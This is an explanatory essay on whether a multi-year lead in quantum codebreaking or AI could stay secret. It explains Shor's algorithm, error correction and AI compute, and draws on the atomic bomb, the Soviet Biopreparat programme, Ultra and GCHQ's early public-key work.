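# Could a multi-year lead in quantum computing or AI stay hidden?

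## What it means for a lead to be hidden

A few states and companies spend heavily to be first in quantum computing and artificial intelligence (AI), and much of the work happens out of public view. A lead is the calendar time between one group reaching a capability and the next group reaching it. It is hidden if rivals, or the public, do not know that it exists or how large it is. The practical question is who else would know, and when, if one group could already break the encryption that protects most internet traffic, or had an AI model far stronger than any on sale. In a transcript on openparliament.ca, a Canadian member of parliament asks a committee's witnesses a version of this question: "Would we ever know when a quantum computer starts launching an attack?"

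The public record shows only that nobody has demonstrated such a computer. The usual reply is the stronger claim that none exists. Johnson (2026) states this flatly in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, and most specialists would agree. How much the two claims differ depends on how well an owner could conceal the machine.

### Ideas, skill, machines and use

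Four kinds of things can be secret, and they leak in different ways. An idea is the easiest to keep secret. An algorithm or a flaw in a cipher fits on a few pages, nothing has to be built, and perhaps a dozen people know it. In December 2026, for example, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but they withheld the methods and exact dates from their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Secrecy does not prevent independent rediscovery, in which a second group finds the same result without learning it from the first.

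Engineering skill spreads less easily. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and struggle to write down. Examples include how to tune several hundred quantum memory elements so that they do not disturb one another, and what to do when a costly AI training run starts to go wrong in its third week. Because documents contain little of this knowledge, a rival would gain much more of it by hiring an engineer than by stealing them.

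A working machine takes up space, draws power and contains parts that somebody sold. In AI, the "machine" consists of a data centre and a trained model, which is a file. Satellite photographs can show the size of the data centre but reveal nothing about the model.

An owner can also hide how it uses a capability. A state might disclose that it has a large quantum computer but conceal that it uses the machine to read other states' messages. An AI company might announce a model without saying that its own staff had already been using it for months. Many secrets are lost through use, since anyone who acts on a decrypted message risks revealing that they have read it.

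Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the rest. For example, the quantum algorithm that threatens today's encryption was published in 1994, but since then there has been no machine large enough to run it.

### Three clocks

A group's lead is the time from its first success at something until a rival matches it. Two other periods start at the same moment: one ends when a rival learns of the success, and the other when the public does. The three can differ greatly in length.

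| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2030 | An agency in country A breaks a full-length encryption key on a quantum computer |
| March 2032 | A defector tells country B's intelligence service about the machine |
| March 2035 | Country B's own machine breaks a key of the same length |
| March 2041 | A retired official's memoir tells the public |

Country A led country B by five years. It hid the lead from B for two years and from the public for eleven. From 2032, B could change its own ciphers, while banks and hospitals, including B's own, kept using the old ones. The public remained unaware for six years after B caught up, when both governments had the capability.

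If there is no defector, Country B reaches the goal in 2035 and believes it is first. The lead has ended without B ever knowing about it, so a hidden lead can end without anyone exposing it.

In real cases, too, rivals and the public have learned of advances at different times. Parker (2023), in *When a Quantum Computer Is Able to Break Our Encryption*, recounts that most experts had read Google's landmark 2019 quantum computing paper a month before it was published, because a NASA employee had posted a draft by mistake. A group can also learn of a lead in stages, and can know that it exists without knowing its size. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a post that the head of the internet company Cloudflare wrote after the disclosure of December 2026, saying that his company had received a briefing it could not yet share in full. Lynn (2026), in *What's With The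 Sudden Sense Of Urgency About 'Q-Day'?*, observed that the public at that point had a warning without the reasons for it.

### Quantum computers and encryption

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit, the basic memory element of a quantum computer, can be in a weighted combination of both. Measuring a qubit turns it into 0 or 1, with probabilities set by the weights. Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ weights. A quantum algorithm changes these weights so that those of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers add up. This works only for problems with the right structure, including some that today's encryption relies on.

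In RSA, one of the two families of public-key encryption in wide use, the owner of a key publishes a number N that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can split N into those primes can reconstruct the private key. Shor's algorithm does this by choosing a number a and dividing a, a², a³ and so on by N. The remainders repeat with some period r. For N = 15 and a = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1 before they start over, so r is 4. Raising a to the power r/2 gives 49, and the algorithm uses the numbers on either side, 48 and 50. The greatest common divisor of 48 and 15 is 3, and that of 50 and 15 is 5, which are the two primes. Some choices of a fail, and the algorithm then tries another. When N is 2,048 bits long, no published method lets an ordinary computer find r in any useful time. A quantum computer can hold all the exponents in superposition and extract r directly.

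The other family, elliptic-curve cryptography, works by adding points on a curve. The public key is a point Q = kP, where everybody knows P but only the owner knows k. A quantum computer can find k using the function f(a, b) = aP + bQ. Raising a by k and lowering b by 1 leaves the value unchanged, so the pattern of repetition reveals k. Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* notes that this family secures most blockchain networks, including Bitcoin and Ethereum.

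Errors stand in the way of running Shor's algorithm on a real encryption key, which takes billions of operations. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* that by the end of 2025, several types of hardware could perform two-qubit operations with better than 99.9% accuracy. At exactly 99.9%, a run of 1,000 operations finishes without an error about 37% of the time, and a run of 10,000 does so about once in 22,000 attempts.

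Error correction gets round this by spreading the information of one logical qubit over many physical qubits, the error-prone elements themselves. The machine keeps measuring whether neighbouring physical qubits agree, which locates faults without disturbing the stored information. But the added qubits bring faults of their own. If the physical error rate p is above a certain threshold, a bigger code makes matters worse. Below the threshold, each enlargement lowers the logical error rate, roughly as

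logical error rate ≈ A × (p / threshold)^((d+1)/2)

where A is a constant and d, the code's "distance", measures its size. Suppose that p is a tenth of the threshold and A is 0.1. Then d = 19 brings the logical error rate down to about one in a hundred billion. In the layout that researchers have studied most, such a logical qubit takes 2d² − 1 = 721 physical qubits. An attack on current keys needs upwards of a thousand logical qubits, so at this rate the machine would have most of a million physical ones. This is why "below threshold" counts as a milestone: past it, the remaining problem is largely one of building more of the same, though building more of the same is hard enough.

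A resource estimate calculates how many qubits, operations and hours a given attack would need. A machine that meets those requirements is a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, or CRQC. *AI and encryption* (Membrey, 2026) puts the estimate for breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key at a billion qubits in 2012, 20 million in 2019 and under a million in 2025. Today's best machines with low enough error rates have hundreds. For elliptic curves, Physics World reports a Google estimate of 18 minutes on 500,000 qubits. Most of the fall in the estimates came from theoretical advances, which are the easiest kind of progress to hide. Aaronson expects that the people who make detailed estimates will at some point stop publishing them, and says this may already have happened.

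A CRQC could also decrypt messages recorded before it was built. When two computers open a secure connection, they use RSA or elliptic curves to agree on a temporary key, then encrypt their messages with that key and an ordinary cipher. Shor's algorithm can recover the key from the opening exchange without breaking the cipher, so anyone who recorded the whole session could read it years later. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and sets rules for protecting American ones, warned in December 2026 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted material for this purpose. The danger depends on how long the material must stay secret. The physicist Raymond Laflamme, speaking to Physics World, contrasted a credit card number, which will have changed within ten years, with the description of a classified technology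 that has to stay secret for twenty.

Digital signatures, which let a phone check that an update came from its maker, rely on the same mathematics. The danger for signatures is forgery, which NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) calls "Trust Now, Forge Later" and lists alongside the threat to stored traffic.

Post-quantum cryptography replaces the vulnerable mathematics with problems that Shor's algorithm does not solve. It runs on ordinary computers, often on the hardware already in place. Nobody has proved it secure, and confidence in it rests on years of failed attacks. NIST (2026), the American standards body, said in December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after reviewing new AI-assisted research on the mathematics behind them. Switching protects only data sent afterwards, so anything an adversary has already copied remains as exposed as before.

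### What an AI lead consists of

A modern AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts until the model predicts its training data well. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, so outsiders count chips and power lines to estimate a developer's progress. These counts can understate progress if a better training method gets more out of the same hardware, or overstate it if a large data centre is serving customers instead of training models.

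Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, test it freely and build on it. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and users see only its answers. A rival can still copy some of its abilities by training another model on those answers, a technique called distillation, but can't do this with a model that the developer hasn't released. Release therefore often starts diffusion, the spread of a capability from the first group to others, although hiring, spying and independent rediscovery can start it earlier.

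After training a model, a company tunes it further, tests its safety, builds safeguards and decides when to release it commercially. The model is usable for much of that time. Anthropic says that it and OpenAI test what their models can do in cryptography before releasing them, and the weaknesses the two companies reported in 2026 came from such tests. A company therefore gains a capability some time before it releases the model, and comparing two companies' release dates can overstate or understate the real lead, depending on which company waits longer.

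It is also harder to date the start of a lead in AI. A quantum computer either recovers a given key or fails to, so its operators know the day it first succeeds. No equally definite event shows that an AI model has become "far stronger". Two frontier groups (the few teams working at the best level yet reached) may each be ahead at something, so any figure for a lead in AI applies only to a particular test.

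### What depends on the answer

The most immediate use of an answer is deciding when to replace encryption. Under a rule popularized by the cryptographer Michele Mosca, some data will be exposed if the years it must stay secret plus the years the replacement will take exceed the years left until a CRQC exists. Suppose a company needs ten years of secrecy and five years to switch, and expects a CRQC in twelve. Everything it sends from year two until the switch in year five is at risk. The rule depends on when the machine first works, but planners see only the date when somebody announces it. If a rival secretly has the machine in year eight, the exposed traffic goes back to messages the company sent two years ago.

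The official timetables leave a good deal of room for a hidden lead. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan, which will disallow quantum-vulnerable public-key methods after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Google has set itself a target of 2029, according to TechRadar's *The quantum countdown*. Membrey, whose employer sells post-quantum protection, cites a survey in which experts put the average chance of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer within ten years at between 28% and 49%. Parker points out that once people think it even plausible that such a machine exists, most vulnerable organisations will hurry to switch to post-quantum methods, and the machine will lose most of its value against new traffic. This gives its owner a strong reason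 to keep it secret.

A rival's silence is hard to interpret because unsuccessful programmes may be silent too. Suppose an analyst gives a 5% chance that a foreign programme has succeeded, and thinks a successful programme would stay silent 90% of the time. If unsuccessful programmes are silent 60% of the time, observing silence raises the 5% to about 7%. If they are silent only 10% of the time, it raises the 5% to about 32%. Silence is therefore much stronger evidence in a field where unsuccessful programmes usually publish. If a field stops publishing, even for good reasons, everyone in it loses this warning sign.

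An agreement between rivals is easier to verify when the work it limits is hard to hide. Inspectors can in principle check a limit on training compute by counting chips, visiting data centres or metering their electricity. They would have almost nothing to check if a rival promised not to look for a new attack on a cipher, because that work may need only a few people and time on computers already in use for other things.

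## Two secret weapons programmes: the atomic bomb and Soviet biological weapons

The American atomic bomb project of the 1940s and the Soviet biological weapons programme of the 1970s and 1980s each employed tens of thousands of people in secret. Soviet intelligence had reports on the bomb project while physicists were still arguing over whether a bomb was possible. American and British intelligence did not learn how large the biological weapons programme was until almost eighteen years after Soviet leaders had approved it.

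### Physicists stop publishing

Fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus, became public knowledge almost immediately after its discovery in December 1938. By the end of April 1939, journals had reported that each uranium nucleus releases a few neutrons when it splits. Those neutrons could split other nuclei and start a chain reaction.

Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, tried to keep that last result private. In March 1939 Szilard and a few friends proposed that physicists outside the dictatorships keep submitting papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that editors delay printing them. Manuscripts would go only to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Physicists at Columbia University agreed, some reluctantly, as did a laboratory in Washington and several leading figures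 in Britain. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. They doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and they needed the credit to raise money for research on nuclear power. A mistaken press release had also led them to think that Americans had already published. They published their estimate of the number of neutrons per fission on 22 April, and physicists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments to uranium.

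In the open discussion, physicists who doubted that a uranium bomb was practical had in mind tons of natural uranium, which is 99.3% uranium-238 and only 0.7% uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, proposed separating out the uranium-235 and building the bomb from that alone, a possibility that "seems to have been overlooked". They estimated the amount needed in kilograms and compared the blast to that of 1,000 tons of dynamite. Their argument fits on a few pages, and writers on quantum codebreaking now cite it as a precedent. The two men, refugees working in Birmingham, sent it to the British government instead of a journal. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, the resulting committee could not admit them as members because they were refugees, so its chairman made them consultants. The committee's report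 in the summer of 1941 significantly influenced the American programme.

In the United States, a second attempt at secrecy succeeded in June 1940, as German armies overran France. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee cleared the harmless ones for publication and circulated the rest among a small number of physicists. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, which addressed the worry about credit that had helped to end the first pact. The government took no part. APS News (2024) describes letters from the 1940s in which three leading physicists debated when to release secret research of this kind. One important result slipped through because the Berkeley researchers who reported it had not seen its connection with bombs. The *Physical Review*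 published their letter on the first step in making plutonium on 15 June.

The halt probably did most harm to the German project. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon at Columbia and found that it absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but gave way when a senior colleague asked. Later that year, German physicists measured carbon, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Germany's project had other handicaps, and Weart says only that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The Germans also had the equipment to rediscover the figure, and Szilard could not have counted on them getting it wrong.

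### What the silence gave away

The censorship itself was public knowledge. TIME reported it and added that the *Physical Review* had so little left to print that it now came out once a month instead of twice.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals and found that Britain, the United States and Germany had published nothing on fission for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library, a science library. He concluded that all three were working on a bomb. That April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to "build the uranium bomb without delay", according to the encyclopedia article *Georgy Flerov*.

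Flerov's inference was good because fission had been one of the most heavily studied topics in physics. But he could not infer from the silence how far anyone had got. The first American reactor was still eight months away, and Germany had gone just as quiet even though its army was about to give up on producing a bomb during the war.

Moscow had also been alerted before Flerov's letter. In February 1941 the physicist Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, argued for military work on atomic energy, relying mostly on foreign research papers. Soviet agents in London passed on the British committee's findings that autumn. It is therefore hard to say how much Flerov added, though he reached his conclusion using only a library.

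The best-known Soviet source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who went to the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos with a British team. By June 1945 he had given his Soviet contact a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Americans exploded the first one on 16 July, in the Trinity test in New Mexico. The American public first heard of the project on 6 August, after the bombing of Hiroshima, years after Moscow had learned of it.

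A few days later the US government published an official history by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report left out the design of the bomb but described the main ways of producing uranium-235 and plutonium. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* quotes physicists who wrote a book on the subject in 1946 and insisted that any physicist could have worked out its contents from the Smyth Report and the recent literature. Their claim applied to the physics, not to building the plants.

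### A four-year lead and an eight-year forecast

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after Trinity. American intelligence had expected the lead to last about twice as long. Declassified documents collected by Burr (2009) show that in July 1948 the director of the CIA gave mid-1953 as the "most probable date" and called mid-1950 "remotely possible". On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test, CIA analysts who had not heard about it repeated the 1953 forecast. The director later told Congress that the error was only "a few months", which is true if measured from mid-1950 rather than mid-1953.

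Espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two, according to Burr, who cites the historian David Holloway. Without it, the first Soviet test would have come between the summers of 1950 and 1951, still about two or three years before mid-1953. On these figures, spying explains between a quarter and a half of the error.

Some of the rest comes from knowing that a bomb works. Before Trinity, the Americans had to fund several ways of producing bomb material at once, since any of them might have failed. After Hiroshima, Soviet planners knew that a bomb was possible, and they learned from the Smyth Report which routes led to one. Nobody can say how many months this knowledge saved, because only the first country to build a bomb did so without it. The Soviet Union gained the knowledge that a bomb was possible without any effort, and the United States could not have used the bomb without revealing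 that it worked.

Neither advantage gave the Soviets any plutonium, however. Their production reactor started up in mid-1948, and the test followed about a year later. The Soviet crash programme took four years from August 1945, whereas the Americans had needed just under three from the army's takeover of their project in 1942. The Soviets had a description of the finished bomb, but they had lost much of their industry in the war and had to find their own uranium. Some of the delay came from a lack of tacit knowledge.

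The CIA also made mistakes. Its agents had learned that plants in the Soviet zone of Germany were producing distilled metallic calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal from ore, but the analysts writing the forecasts failed to consider this.

### How air sampling caught the test

Moscow wanted to keep its success quiet so as not to spur the Americans on, and did not know that they could detect a test. The Americans had only recently gained this ability, and a Soviet test in 1947 would have come before their detection network existed. In September 1947 General Eisenhower, then army chief of staff, had assigned the air force to build a detection system, and a provisional network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949.

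A nuclear explosion in the open air produces fine dust containing fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms, and the wind can carry it for thousands of kilometres. On 3 September 1949, five days after the test, an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters that trapped such dust. When it landed, a Geiger counter detected radioactivity on the filters. This was the system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 all had natural causes.

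Laboratories could tell a bomb from a natural source by the mixture of elements in the dust. They could also date the explosion, because fission products decay at different, known rates. Barium-140, for example, has a half-life of 12.8 days, and strontium-90 has one of about 29 years. If the ratio of barium to strontium has dropped to three quarters of its value at fission, the explosion happened about five days earlier. The air force's analysts concluded that a plutonium bomb had exploded between 27 and 30 August. British planes collected further samples north of Scotland, and the US Navy found more in rainwater from Alaska and Washington.

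Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. He did not reveal how it had been detected, but Soviet spies at the British embassy found out. Moscow did not admit to a test and tried to give the false impression that it had possessed the bomb since 1947.

The Americans learned from air sampling within days of the Soviet test that their monopoly was over, but the sampling had not detected any of the four years of work before it.

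The next interval, for the hydrogen bomb, is harder to state, because the answer depends on which tests one pairs.

| American test | Soviet test | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First two-stage device, November 1952 | Single-stage thermonuclear device, August 1953 | 9 months |
| First two-stage device, November 1952 | First two-stage device, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Two-stage device with solid fuel, March 1954 | First two-stage device, November 1955 | 21 months |

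The CIA's own historians used the first pairing when they wrote of "a scant nine months", a phrase quoted in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. But the Soviet device of August 1953 surrounded a fission core with layers of fusion fuel, a design that does not allow a much larger explosion. In a two-stage bomb, a fission explosion compresses a separate fusion stage, which designers can make almost as large as they like. The Soviet Union first tested one in late 1955, as analysts later concluded from evidence that included an eyewitness account published by the National Security Archive (2018). The third row allows for the fact that the American device of 1952 was as big as a house and ran on refrigerated liquid fuel, so no aircraft could have dropped it. Both figures would mislead a general who wanted to know when the other side could destroy a city with a single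 two-stage bomb, because nine months is too short and three years is too long.

### Biopreparat

Biological weapons spread disease-causing microbes or toxins. The United States announced the end of its programme in November 1969. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. It took effect in March 1975. During the negotiations, the two superpowers had removed a British proposal for on-site inspections.

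By then the Soviet Union had already decided to break the treaty. At the end of 1971, according to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme, which dated from 1928. The aim was to use genetic engineering, then new, to produce microbes that would defeat vaccines and antibiotics. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, traces the idea to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with influence over the Soviet leadership. Former colleagues thought he cared little for weapons and saw them as a way to get money for Soviet biology.

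Much of the work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that the leadership set up in 1973. Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* puts the whole programme at 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff, of whom roughly 30,000 worked for Biopreparat. Many of Biopreparat's sites also made veterinary and pharmaceutical products for sale, some for export.

Secrecy inside the programme worked by levels. A new recruit might study how a bacterium causes disease, and was told not to talk to the laboratory next door. At the second level, scientists were told that their work was for defence against an aggressive American programme. They learned that it was offensive only at the third level. Few ever knew the full scope of the work, even at their own institute. Zilinskas adds that the programme had a higher classification than the nuclear one because nuclear weapons were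 legal.

It is hard to say how large a lead this produced, because the United States had stopped developing such weapons and no other rival was trying to catch up. Historians also differ on how usable the Soviet weapons were. Leitenberg says that by 1990 the Soviet Union had proof-tested thirteen agents and could have made thousands of tons within a year of an order, but that its stockpile still consisted of older, unmodified strains. He found no evidence of a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles. Smithson, relying partly on Biopreparat's former deputy director Ken Alibek, describes plans to load smallpox and plague onto SS-18 missiles. Both accounts rely heavily on the testimony of former staff, since most of the official record remains closed.

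### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 maintenance staff at Compound 19, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, failed to replace a filter, and anthrax spores blew over the neighbourhood downwind. At least 68 people died. Ten days later, by Smithson's account, a district epidemiologist told local doctors that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak. Moscow kept to this story for thirteen years.

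News of the outbreak reached the West through emigrants. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, date the first report, in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt, to October 1979. American analysts, who now knew what to look for, went back to satellite images and intercepted signals they had held since the spring and found roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the defence minister.

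According to the U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, most American agencies had concluded by March 1980 that there was a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons programme. One of their arguments, like Flerov's, was based on silence: Soviet officials usually announced natural epidemics, but this time they had said nothing. The State Department accepted that the accident involved weapons stocks but saw too little evidence of current production.

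Independent scientists were harder to convince. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime opponent of biological weapons, to examine its case, and he doubted it. The intelligence was mostly second-hand, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk had noticed nothing unusual. Washington had also accused Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and the evidence had not supported that charge. Anthrax was endemic to the Sverdlovsk region, and in 1988, after Soviet doctors had presented autopsy data in the United States, Meselson called the meat story "completely plausible".

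Meselson changed his mind once he was able to visit Sverdlovsk. In 1992 and 1993 his team saw autopsy material that showed victims had inhaled the spores, and plotted where people had been at the time. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), which he and his colleagues published, showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the military site to the southern edge of the city, and that livestock had died further along the same line.

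Even then, the size of the release remained in dispute. Meselson's team estimated between a few milligrams and a gram, Smithson gives about 100 grams, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency had said in 1986 that it could have been ten kilograms. The amount bears on whether the Soviet Union broke the treaty, which allows small quantities for defensive research.

### What the West suspected and what it missed

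Western governments strongly suspected a violation from 1980 onwards and said so publicly. In *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a booklet published in 1986, the Defense Intelligence Agency accused the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive programme.

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. He described a Soviet biological weapons programme ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Wampler and Blanton write that the Reagan administration's accusations, which critics had thought overblown, "understated the problem". The programme's existence had been openly suspected for nearly a decade, but its size had stayed hidden since the end of 1971.

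Moscow kept up the deception even after it knew Pasechnik had defected. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes internal Kremlin papers that show officials arguing over it. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested telling the West a little more about Sverdlovsk. The defence minister objected that this would contradict everything the country had said before, and the foreign ministry withdrew the wording. In May the American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest. That August, foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze's talking points for his American counterpart included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." Western experts toured some of the sites in January 1991 and came away more suspicious, but without an admission.

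That came only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, told President Bush in February 1992 that the accusations were true. He said so publicly that spring. The public learned more slowly than governments did. Pasechnik's name first appeared in the British press in January 1993, in The Spectator (1993), more than three years after he arrived. Not everything has come out. Russian officials later went back to denying that the programme was offensive, and when Leitenberg wrote in 2014, three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

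### Why one secret failed and the other held

The Soviet programme had about 65,000 staff and produced no high-level defector before 1989, so the number of people involved does not explain the difference. Many of the staff suspected what their work was for, but they had nobody to tell because they lived in closed cities, the KGB watched them, and only a handful of the most trusted could travel abroad. Los Alamos had guards and censors too, but it recruited from an international community of physicists, some of whom had political loyalties that the guards knew nothing about.

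Biological weapons facilities were also easier to pass off as civilian. In the 1940s a plutonium plant had no civilian purpose, whereas a fermenter that grows anthrax can also make vaccines. Smithson notes that biological weapons sites show few signs on the outside, and that it is hardly easier to tell peaceful work from military work on the inside. The Soviet Union also relied on factories that could start production at short notice, which left inspectors with less to find than large stockpiles would have.

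Perhaps the clearest evidence comes from testing, because the Soviet Union tested both kinds of weapon. The police state guarded its atomic project so well that the CIA misjudged its progress by almost four years, yet one explosion revealed the bomb within five days. The Soviet military also tested smallpox, plague and anthrax in the open air, on animals on an island in the Aral Sea, but filters in Alaska could not detect those tests. When a pathogen escaped, it looked like an ordinary outbreak of disease. A test in 1971 caused a smallpox outbreak in the nearby town of Aralsk, eight years before Sverdlovsk.

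The two rivals also differed in how hard they looked for each other's secret programmes. Soviet intelligence made the American bomb a priority early on. American officials had concluded that biological weapons were of little military use, and in 1969 the CIA believed that Soviet commanders were sceptical of them too.

Because biological weapons leave so few traces, it is also hard for a country to prove that it has given them up. KGB officers told Biopreparat's scientists that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme. Until 1971, the FBI and the US Army had encouraged this belief by using a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of such a programme. Zilinskas lists Soviet distrust of the American renunciation among the reasons the Soviet programme expanded, though Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that the false reports had not influenced the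 decision to expand it. Soviet intelligence never found a secret American programme because none existed, but people who were hiding a programme of their own could not take this as proof that the Americans had stopped.

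## Secret discoveries in cryptography, from wartime codebreaking to the present

Codebreaking leaves even fewer traces than a biological weapons laboratory, because a message looks the same to its recipient whether or not someone else has read it. Historians can still measure how long outsiders took to find a method independently, and how long the public took to learn that someone had found it in secret.

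### Ultra

In the Second World War the German armed forces enciphered much of their radio traffic on Enigma, a machine whose rotating wheels changed the substitution of letters with every keystroke. Polish mathematicians had worked out the wiring of the wheels at the end of 1932. Poland hid this lead from Britain and France for six and a half years, until July 1939, a few weeks before Germany invaded. Britain's leading Enigma specialist had been stuck on one detail, the order in which the keys connected to the first wheel. The Poles had correctly guessed that the order was alphabetical.

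From 1940, codebreakers at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London, read a growing share of the traffic. Special liaison officers showed the resulting intelligence, called "Ultra", to a few commanders and then took the paper back. Before attacking a target known only from Ultra, a commander had to arrange another plausible explanation for how he had found it. In the Mediterranean, decrypts gave the routes of ships supplying the German army in North Africa. The British would send a reconnaissance plane where the ships' crews could see it, and attack afterwards. According to one often-told account, they once had no time to stage a sighting, so they radioed congratulations to an imaginary agent in Naples in a cipher they expected the Germans to read.

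The harm done by these precautions is easy to exaggerate. Historians who went through the decrypts found that they had not clearly identified Coventry as the target of the November 1940 raid in time for anyone to choose between defending the city and protecting Ultra. This contradicts F. W. Winterbotham, who had helped run the distribution of Ultra and later claimed that Churchill let the Luftwaffe bomb Coventry to protect the secret.

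Admiral Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, suspected more than once that the Allies were reading his signals. His experts investigated and blamed spies, radar or direction-finding, because they believed that Enigma had too many settings for anyone to search. The Atlantic submarines nevertheless changed to an Enigma with a fourth wheel in February 1942, and Bletchley could not read their messages for ten months. For much of that time, German codebreakers were reading the cipher that Allied navies used for convoys, which the Allies trusted and did not replace until mid-1943.

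Roughly ten thousand people worked for Bletchley by the end of the war, and almost none spoke publicly about their work. French and Polish authors had published parts of the story by 1973, but most of the English-speaking public first heard of it in 1974 from Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret*, 34 years after the British began reading Enigma. Soviet intelligence had known since the war, because John Cairncross, a Soviet agent at Bletchley, passed decrypts to his handlers.

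### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Enigma, like every other cipher of its time, required users to agree on a secret key before exchanging messages. In the late 1960s Britain's armed forces expected that every soldier would soon carry a radio, and that the cost of distributing keys would become unmanageable. Singh (1999) recounts in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* that the armed forces took the problem to James Ellis of GCHQ, the successor to Bletchley Park, at the beginning of 1969.

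Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, himself included, thought secret communication was impossible without a shared secret. He changed his mind after reading a 1944 American report on a way to protect telephone calls. The listener adds noise to the line while the other person speaks, then subtracts it. An eavesdropper hears only noise, and the speaker needs no key. Ellis then worked out that a recipient could, in principle, take part in encrypting written messages in a similar way.

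His proof, which he circulated inside GCHQ in January 1970, uses three enormous tables that anyone may own. The recipient picks a secret number k, looks up the matching x in the first table, and sends x openly. The sender looks up x and the message in the second table, which gives the encrypted text. The recipient then looks up that text and k in the third table to recover the message. If the tables are large and random enough, an eavesdropper who sees x cannot work out k. Simon Singh's website compares the idea to handing out open padlocks, which anyone can snap shut on a box but only the owner can unlock. But nobody could build tables that large, and for three years GCHQ's mathematicians failed to find a formula that could replace them.

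Clifford Cocks found a workable method in about half an hour. He had joined GCHQ in September 1973 with a background in number theory, and did not know that his colleagues were stuck. In *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, Cocks (1973) proposed that the recipient multiply two secret primes and send the product N to the sender. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N, and sends back the remainder. With N = 15 and the message 7, the remainder is 13. The recipient knows that 15 is 3 × 5 and can use this to undo the encryption for each prime separately. For the prime 5, the recipient cubes 13 and divides by 5, which leaves 2. For the prime 3, the recipient only has to divide 13 by 3, which leaves 1. The only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 5 and 1 when divided by 3 is 7. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described essentially the same method in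 April 1977, with a freer choice of the power. It is known as RSA, after their initials.

Cocks's friend Malcolm Williamson tried to find a flaw in the method and came up with alternatives instead. Williamson (1974), in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, described a scheme that works like a box with two padlocks. The sender locks the box, the recipient adds a second lock, the sender removes the first, and the recipient removes the second. Williamson's later and simpler method lets two people create a shared key in public. They agree on a base x and a modulus q, and each chooses a secret number, a or b. One sends the remainder of xᵃ on division by q, and the other sends that of xᵇ. Each raises the number they receive to their own secret power, and both get the remainder of xᵃᵇ. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published this method in November 1976. Williamson had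 written it up that August, three months earlier. Singh's account dates his idea to early 1974, which would make the lead almost three years.

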